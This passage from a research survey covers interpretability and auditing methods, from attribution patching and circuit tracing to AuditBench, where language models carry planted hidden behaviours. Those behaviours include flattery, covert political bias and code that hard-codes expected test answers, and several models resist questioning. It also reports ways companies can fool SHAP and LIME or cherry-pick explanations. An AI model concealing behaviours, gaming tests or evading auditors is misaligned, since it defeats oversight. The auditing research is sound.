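The score works better without components whose activity barely changes. It then ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time, compared with 70% for the full sample from Pythia-410M. But in another test on the same model, the threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10%. An auditor should therefore calibrate the threshold on some exact measurements from the model under audit. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses such measurements to learn the typical errors and adjust the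 other estimates directly.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Even exact patching gives different results for different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 on many prompts for the same task. For a given edge, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and with the fast estimates it often exceeded the mean.

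Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. Bringing the standard error down to 10% of the mean takes 25 prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 100 if it equals the mean. However, averaging doesn't remove the error from using a slope, because that error may not cancel across prompts.

The variation matters more once a researcher decides which edges belong to the circuit, since a small change in an edge's score can then add or remove it. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and reran the whole procedure each time. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that average, two circuits with 25 edges each would share 18.

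New prompts from the same generator gave a higher index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. The paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks, so these averages aren't strictly comparable.

The choice of method had an even larger effect. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, some settings produced circuits with an index below 0.1 against the most typical circuit. But many of the circuits in that comparison didn't work. On the names task, these failing circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. An auditor should reject such a circuit whether or not a rerun reproduces it.

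Méloux and colleagues suggest an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit can pass that test and still be wrong, just as SHAP explanations computed with K-means backgrounds were consistent but inaccurate. Proofs about circuits address a different part of the problem and exist only for limited settings.

Some of the variation may also be in the model. Sun (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sorting the problems by the number of digits in each number. The rankings of the important edges fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number used a different pattern from problems with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In such a case, one averaged circuit would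 hide a weakness, so the auditor should report a circuit for each kind of problem.

### Replacing the model with something easier to read

Patching shows how much a component matters but not what it does. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many each respond to several unrelated things. One solution is to train a surrogate with units that are easier to describe. These units are usually called features, but unlike input features such as income, they are learned from the model's activity.

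In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such surrogates for an 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each surrogate keeps the model's original attention heads but replaces its MLP layers, which contain its neurons and process each word's position separately, with learned features. Only a few of these features are active at a time.

The largest surrogate for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was very confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The surrogate's average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the surrogate for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

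A surrogate that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, spell out the steps for an image generator:

1. Hold the attention patterns at the values they take on this input.
2. Hold the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at their values too.
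3. Replace each MLP layer with the surrogate, and add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the surrogate's output.

With the error terms added, the surrogate has the same output as the original model on that input. This is not evidence that the surrogate is right, because the error terms would make the outputs match for any surrogate, even one that always returned zero.

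Suppose a surrogate approximates the credit model 0.2*a* + 0.3*bc* as 0.2*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.1*c*. For the applicant with all three features at 1, it gives 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the error term is 0.1. If the bank withdraws its verification of the savings (*c* = 0), the real score drops to 0.2. The surrogate gives 0.3, and adding the same error term brings it to 0.4.

Auditors should therefore check explanations against experiments that change the model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off learned features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores from their graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a useful guide to which features affect which.

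Directly comparing changes in the two models showed weaker agreement. One layer after a change, the effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the squared error was already about 40% of the size of the effect. The errors grew considerably over later layers. Larger surrogates reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately but were worse at predicting the size of a change's effects.

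### What the graphs leave out

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the connections in these graphs give exact direct effects only when attention patterns and normalisation factors are held fixed. The graphs therefore don't show the effect a word has by changing where the model directs its attention.

Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". Their graph linked the letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but showed almost no influence from "National". They suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns. If so, its low score is a false negative that a better surrogate for the MLP layers wouldn't fix.

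The full graphs are also too large to read, so researchers remove most of the nodes. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. Roughly speaking, this means 30% of the input to the important nodes came from error terms or removed nodes.

A surrogate can also get the order of the computation wrong. Ameisen and colleagues used features that can write to all later layers, which makes the graphs shorter. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a surrogate with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, while theirs collapsed it into a single layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model with a known mechanism that surrogates of this kind can replace a deep chain of steps with a sum of shallow ones without changing the output. The usual training penalty on active features can encourage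 this mistake. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models.

The best use of such a graph is to suggest an experiment. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before writing the word that follows. Their graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Amplifying them helped models that had chosen the wrong article, while amplifying random features did not. But switching off or amplifying the planned-word features had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", so the planned word explains only part of how the models choose.

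### Reading the neurons directly

If neurons were easy to interpret, an auditor wouldn't need a surrogate or its error terms. Ameisen and colleagues found that their learned features did substantially better than neurons on measures of interpretability and accuracy. Several studies from 2026 are more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders, another common source of learned features. They then used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons.

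*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, published by Anthropic in November 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. The same neuron may add the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker and the other about a Gospel writer. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

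*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, also concludes that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token raised one large model's loss by 2.9%.

It is less clear whether this makes large models easy to audit. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% to 22% as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an auditor has more to read.

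Using neurons removes the surrogate's errors, but an auditor who estimates the neurons' effects with attribution patching, which uses gradients, still has to check those estimates. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to break models down completely into interpretable parts, and now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

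### Influence estimates against retraining

Influence functions estimate how leaving out a training example would change an output, without retraining the model. If *f* is the output to explain, *n* the number of training examples, θ the trained parameters, ℓ(*z*, θ) the loss on the example *z*, and *H* now the curvature of the average training loss, then removing *z* changes the output by approximately

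$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

This is another first-order estimate, so it works best when removing the example changes the model very little. In ordinary linear regression, the true effect is the estimate divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's leverage, or how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself. With 1,000 examples and ten coefficients, the average leverage is 0.01 and the estimate is typically about 1% too small. Auditors are often looking for unusual examples, and for one with a leverage of 0.5, the estimate is only half the true effect.

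Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind the formula. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and there are many different minima it could approach. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence estimates for neural networks often disagree with the results of retraining without the example. They agree much better with how the trained model would change if it were pushed away from fitting the example while its other predictions stayed close to what they were. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened without the example therefore faces a specification error.

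Retraining is also a noisy reference, because two runs on the same data can give different models. Suppose that removing one document changes a probability by 0.001, and the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. To reduce the standard error to half the effect, an auditor would need 3,200 runs with the document and 3,200 without it. Researchers therefore usually remove many examples at once, retrain, and check whether the summed estimates predict the changes in output.

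*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that, on tests like this, earlier estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining when the networks are large. The paper's method fixes the random seed and the order of the data, then computes gradients back through the entire training run. Its predictions came close to the results of retraining, including for fine-tuned language models. But it must repeat this backward pass for each output it explains, and it needs a record of the training run that only the developer is likely to have.

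Even a method that perfectly predicts the effect of retraining without a document can miss the source of an answer. If two documents contain the same fact, removing only one may not change the answer, because the model can still learn the fact from the other. Both documents then get an influence near zero, like the two inputs of an OR gate in activation patching. The auditor has to remove every document that contains the fact to find out whether the model depends on it.

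## Audits with planted faults and studies of human analysts

The errors measured so far are numerical differences, which don't show whether an auditor will reach the right verdict. An auditor could find the right fault with a rough explanation or learn nothing from an exact one. To test whether explanations help, researchers plant a known fault in a model and check whether an investigator finds it, or give people explanations and check whether they make better decisions. These experiments seldom compare an exact explanation with its approximation, so they measure how useful explanations are but not how much harm the approximation does.

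### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. A third, given a programming problem with no solution, writes code that returns the answers the tests expect. Each behaviour has four versions, making 56 models in all. The versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how often it reveals the behaviour when asked.

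The investigator was also an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
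|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. They take the model out of its usual role as an assistant answering questions, in which it rarely reveals the planted fault. A second language model helps by writing 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returning all the responses. Without this helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

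Five of the tools used the model's internal activity. Two steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to that activity. The other three made the activity readable as learned features from a sparse autoencoder, likely next words, or plain-language descriptions written by another model. The five tools' value depended on the version of the model. For models that resisted questioning less, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference when it had learned from example conversations. For more resistant models, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points with both kinds of training.

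In the hardest of the four groups, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Because there were only 14 behaviours, choosing different ones could easily change differences of a few points between tools. The large gaps between groups are more worrying, because an auditor can't tell in advance which group a real model resembles.

Averages also hide cases in which an internal tool helped substantially. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight using sparse autoencoder features, which included some for AI governance and criticism of government. But with each of two black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15.

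### How much a clean audit is worth

Safety cases often need evidence that a danger is absent, so auditors need to know how much they learn from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like these, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects such behaviours 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. In the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to 8%.

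Repeating the audit helps less than these figures suggest, because auditors tend to miss the same behaviours each time. Auditors using only chat found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. For the model that opposes AI regulation, only one run in 16 succeeded. At that rate, an auditor would need about 47 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour at least once.

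The benchmark is also lenient about false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a sound model. The scoring doesn't penalise the nine wrong guesses in a successful run, but a real auditor would have to follow up all ten guesses.

### Evidence the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They gave each tool's output to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the investigator, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

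One reason is that the investigator didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never called the tool. When it could set the first words of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract investigators. Those who read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found a tendency to defer to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but a concern for animal welfare less often (37, down from 60). Steering the model towards honesty harmed the audits more, because steered models often produced false confessions, which the investigators then pursued.

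The hardest step is getting from evidence to the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. An auditor who already knew about the cheating would see the connection at once, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests.

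Better numerical accuracy would not solve any of these problems. Even an exact attribution is useful only if the investigator looks at it, isn't distracted by the rest of the list and can guess what it means. The gap may narrow with more capable investigators, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and better ones already exist.

It is less clear how far the results apply to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, targeted training changes a small and readable part of a model, so behaviours that arise more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures how much a tool improves an AI investigator's performance, gives a similar warning and adds that results can vary significantly with how the test model was trained.

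### Planted biases in medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied that variation with a fault closer to what a regulator might look for. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: towards a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training examples contained only answers, so any reasoning a model wrote out during the audit was not learned from them.

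An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models three times each. It started with ten answers that showed the bias, which made the task considerably easier than a real audit. It could then question the model and use two of its 15 turns to request the output of an internal tool. A language model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor recovered the racial bias best and the age bias worst. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the score for age by 0.21. The tools therefore helped most clearly with the bias that was easiest to recover, although auditors need them most for biases that are hard to recover.

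Audits without internal tools tended to succeed more when the model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79). Reading what the model writes takes very little computation, so using an internal tool should require evidence that it adds something.

The way a test model is built can make an auditing tool look better or worse than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined a public set of models whose training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no". One of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor who relied on questioning would do badly for a reason unrelated to the hidden rule. In a second public set, of 19 models, reading internal activity as likely words worked better for models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

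Among the medical models with the racial bias, more of the bias was visible in the internal activity of the more accurate models. Among those with the gender bias, less was visible in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the abilities cause the difference. But they are a good reason to distrust a tool's success rate if it was measured only on models trained with a single method.

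### Unknown cues in X-rays and dog photographs

Researchers planted faults in image classifiers before they planted them in language models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. They added a cue to every training image of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved no more than 10%.

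The researchers then compared the explanations with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. A similarity of 1 means the two pictures are identical, and unrelated pictures score close to 0. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.65 on the faulty network, so someone looking for the tag would have found it highlighted.

But the gradient also highlighted the tag on a sound network that ignored it, with a score of 0.56. For dog breeds, the sound network scored 0.76 and the faulty one 0.71. An auditor who took the highlighted tag as proof of a fault would have judged both networks faulty. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the gradient methods, even for someone who knew about it.

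A backward pass computes the gradient exactly, so these failures are not due to a shortage of samples. If the auditor only explains images without the tag, even an accurate explanation cannot highlight the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some were told that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median answers.

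| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Averaged gradients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty model. The gradients and the concept test lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is a neutral answer, which doesn't stop a deployment. Participants who saw influential training images gave the sound and faulty models the same median rating.

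Only the concept test, combined with a warning, led people to reject the faulty model. The auditor supplies examples of a suspected concept, such as images with stripes, and the test measures how strongly the model's prediction depends on it. The auditor therefore needs to suspect the right concept beforehand. An auditor who does could also add that concept to some images and see whether the predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established that the networks were faulty.

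*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. A high score would not show whether a person notices the difference.

### Analysts who became more confident but not more accurate

Most people who see Shapley values in their jobs are judging cases rather than auditing models. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values help people judge cases. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud.

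For each case, the participant saw the model's risk score, the applicant's or patient's data and, except in a control condition, an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The participant then decided "risk" or "no risk", and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. The explanations all had the same layout but used eight variants of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features.

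None of the eight variants significantly improved accuracy compared with no explanation. They multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19, well within the margin of error. Confidence rose more clearly, most of all with the conditional variant, which accounts for correlations between features and multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. If 40% of decisions without an explanation were made with strong confidence, the conditional variant would raise that share to about 51%.

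Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. Their concern is reasonable, since accuracy fell sharply on cases where the model's own score was wrong. But the experiment couldn't rule out a useful benefit. For the variant with the best accuracy, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If unaided accuracy were 80%, accuracy with that variant could be anywhere from 77% to 87%.

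The study also found that standard quality measures did not predict what people found helpful. Explanations that scored well on faithfulness tests were not clearer to participants, and participants tended to be less confident with explanations that concentrated on a few features. An auditor therefore can't use a good benchmark score as evidence that an explanation will help its readers.

### Exact and approximate explanations on the same task

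A neural network produced the explanations in this experiment, having learned to predict approximate Shapley values in a single pass that takes milliseconds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared its output with Kernel SHAP run on many samples. The two methods agreed on the most important feature in 90% of cases for the best variants, but in 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for one based on counterfactuals.

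These two variants, which had the least accurate approximations, also raised confidence the most (odds ratios of 1.58 and 1.55). This could be a coincidence, since there are only eight variants and they also differ in what they measure. But it weakens the study's claim that the differences between variants come from their definitions and not from the approximation. The two variants that raised confidence the most also put the wrong feature first in more than a third of cases, by the method's own standard.

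A direct test would show exact values to one group of analysts and fast estimates of the same values to another. None of the studies described here did this, although it is feasible. Half of the models in the fraud experiment were tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% would require about 1,100 reviews per group. The total for both groups is less than Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected, although the test would need somewhat more reviews because those by the same person are not independent.

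The result might differ between tasks. If explanations hardly affect decisions about individual cases, errors in the explanations may not affect them much either. But while a fraud analyst can ignore the attributions and look at the transaction, an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses ethnicity may have nothing else to go by.

### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Auditors often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees considered methods to disagree when they differed in the top features, their order or their signs. They paid little attention to differences in the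 size of the attributions.

The researchers then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts the risk scores of criminal defendants from seven features. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and the input times its gradient in 7.0%.

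The participants' reasons had little to do with the specific model being explained. In about a third of the answers, they considered one method better in general, because of its theory or because it was newer. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. In most of the rest, they said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data.

Relying on intuition to choose between explanations is dangerous in an audit. If a model makes decisions in a way that no sensible person would expect, the faithful explanation will look wrong, and an auditor who picks the more plausible one will tend to discard evidence of the fault.

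More computation would not have resolved these disagreements. Krishna and colleagues used all 128 coalitions of the seven features, so the Kernel SHAP values were already exact for the chosen background data. The other methods still gave different results because they measure different things about the model, as the six methods did for the toy credit model. The preference for Kernel SHAP was defensible only if the participants wanted to know what a Shapley value measures.

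Of the 19 participants who answered, 14 had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve a disagreement, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

Practice doesn't seem to have improved much since then. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Ease of use or good documentation was cited by 53% as a reason for choosing their method, and rigorous research by 29%. About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% either hadn't checked faithfulness or had assumed it. The most common check, also used by 44%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This has the same weakness as relying on intuition, because an explanation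 that matches what experts know about the world may still misdescribe the model.

Even so, about three-quarters of respondents said explanations had helped at least moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

Researchers rarely collect the evidence that would settle whether cheap approximate explanations can be trusted in safety audits. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 56% reported testing faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the counting, and its answers matched a human reader's on 88% of a small sample.

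### Summaries that contradict the numbers

Some proposed systems use a language model to turn attributions into a paragraph of plain English, so a loan officer or a rejected applicant may never see the attributions themselves. This step can introduce errors into the explanation even if the attributions are exact.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system for a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. It averages the attributions from SHAP and LIME and gives the top four, with their signs, to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. They instruct the model to write two or three sentences on how the named features change the risk.

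In one case, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% probability of default. The language model's summary was fluent and correctly described the risk as high, but the reasons it gave were mostly wrong.

| Feature | Attribution | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 (raises risk) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
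| Business venture | −0.072 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |

The summary left out the obvious reason, that the loan was as large as the applicant's annual income. It also attributed the predicted risk to three features that had lowered it. Age wasn't even among the four attributions the language model had received. Pratama and Tseng suspect the model relied on general assumptions about credit, such as that venture loans are risky.

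One case can't establish a failure rate. The language model was also tiny by current standards, and a larger one may copy signs more reliably. But the case does show that careful instructions do not guarantee an accurate summary. Because the system always picked the most likely next word, rerunning it would produce the same mistake and would not reveal the problem.

Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks. A summary must mention only the features supplied, give each one a direction that matches the sign of its attribution, and include the feature with the largest attribution. This summary would have failed all three. If a summary fails, the system can use a fixed template instead. The checks take almost no computation, and an auditor could run them on every letter a lender sends.

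A summary can pass and still repeat an error in the attributions. Here SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them quite differently, and SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. Averaging the two rankings therefore gives one that neither method produced.

Even accurate attributions can mislead a loan applicant. A record of previous defaults ranked sixteenth of the model's 17 inputs, but Pratama and Tseng point out that the lender's own loan grade, which ranked second, already reflects the applicant's credit history. A refusal letter that didn't mention the earlier defaults would describe the model correctly but hide one of the reasons for the refusal.

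## When the audited party wants to mislead

A lender may omit earlier defaults from a refusal letter by accident, but one that expects a lawsuit has a motive to omit them. How much it can hide depends on whether it controls the model, the background data, the explanation method or which explanations the auditor sees.

A company that controls the model can make it look harmless to an explainer. In tests reported in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), LIME and SHAP failed to reveal that models relied on race or gender, even though the models still gave the biased decision for 83% to 100% of real records. A company that supplies the background data can mislead SHAP without changing the model. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues cut the attribution of a sensitive feature by up to 90% without being detected.

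A company's choice of a convenient method or explanation is harder to object to than plain deception, because everything the company hands over may be the correct output of a respectable method.

### Many explanations for one decision

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable wherever the two sides have opposing interests. A program computes these explanations after the decision because nobody can read the reasons directly from the model. When a team debugs its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But a rejected loan applicant needs a true explanation to contest the decision or do better next time, while the bank wants one that the applicant can't contest.

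They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide its output among the features. Every explanation method therefore has to add assumptions. LIME is based on how the model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. Researchers can rule out bad methods, such as one whose explanations stay the same when the model changes. But they can't show that one of the remaining methods is more correct than another, just as they can't show which of two sensible ways to cluster a dataset is right. A bank can therefore compute several explanations and hand over the one it likes best without lying or breaking any rule, and a judge has no grounds to demand a different one.

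Even for small problems, the audited party has many explanations to choose from. On the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, all for the same model. In a toy dataset with two population groups, they changed the background data from one group to the whole dataset, and almost all the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

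The claim that no explanation is more correct than another is too strong when the auditor has a definite question. The six methods applied to the toy credit model disagreed because they measured different things. If the auditor asks how far the applicant's score would fall without savings, the answer is 0.3, and a bank that reports the Shapley value of 0.15 has answered a different question. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because the bank can still choose the question with the most convenient answer if nobody has fixed one.

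### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could specify the method, its settings and the background data before any company computes an explanation. This removes most of the company's choices, but the company still chooses the model.

Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. For a typical person in the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. A bank could train both models and deploy the one whose explanations suit it better. An examiner would struggle to object, because both models predict well.

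This is still better than letting the bank choose its explanations freely, because the bank has to use the model it picks. If SHAP attributes little to gender because the model barely uses gender, the rule has had a good effect. The harmful case is when the explanations change but the decisions don't, as with the earlier formulas 10*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + 19*x*<sub>2</sub>, which gave identical scores but very different attributions. The diabetes experiment doesn't show which case is more common, because the two models may have worked differently.

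A company that knows which explanation method the auditor will run can also look for a model whose behavior that method fails to reveal. For example, exact SHAP values can be zero for a feature that the model uses.

Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that an examiner who can run the model on inputs of their own choosing should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly, with independent reference data. The examiner needs that access anyway, even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model. The examiner's tests can resemble an explanation method, as long as they design and run the tests themselves.

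This is good advice for an examiner who already suspects a particular feature. For example, the examiner can compare a few hundred pairs of inputs that differ only in ethnicity to see whether ethnicity often changes the decision. The advice is less helpful for finding a fault that nobody suspects. Bordt and colleagues also limit their argument to tables of features, so it doesn't directly cover explanations of a language model's internal components.

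### Showing only the convenient explanations

Suppose a bank turns down a woman for a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The bank had stated that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, yet it withheld this one, which changes only her sex. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to define an explanation as cherry-picked if the company's real procedure could have produced another one that ranks higher on its real criterion.

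An auditor sees only the procedure and criterion that the company states. Hinns and colleagues tested how much an auditor can learn from these, using a random forest trained on the Adult income data. They ran the explanation software with ten random seeds, producing up to ten candidate explanations per person. The simulated company avoided explanations that involved changing a person's sex, relationship or marital status. In this test, the auditor had the model, code and seeds, and could recreate every candidate.

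The auditor caught the company when it claimed to report the candidate closest to the original record, because some of the reported explanations weren't the closest. When the company instead claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changed features, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy. Many candidates tie on that criterion, so the company could often find a harmless one that changed equally few features. In the first 100 cases, however, eight explanations changed more features than the best candidate did.

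If 8% of cases reveal the company's deception, a random sample of ten will include none of them 43% of the time. The auditor would need to sample 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

More cases don't help if the company chooses its criterion after seeing the candidates. In one worked example, an explanation that changes the applicant's gender ranks first by number of changed features but second by distance. A company that announces distance as its criterion can report the explanation that ranks first by distance and pass the audit. Hinns and colleagues therefore warn that reproducing a run shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. It doesn't show that the company tried nothing else.

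Detection gets much harder when the auditor doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation software, each with and without the ban on sensitive features, and averaged every run over 500 people. The ban rules out some of the shortest explanations, yet in 25 of the 100 paired comparisons, the runs with the ban changed fewer features on average. The software stops at the first explanation that works, so chance affects the number of features changed more than the ban does. An auditor who relies on quality scores therefore can't tell whether a company's poor scores come from dishonesty or an unlucky seed.

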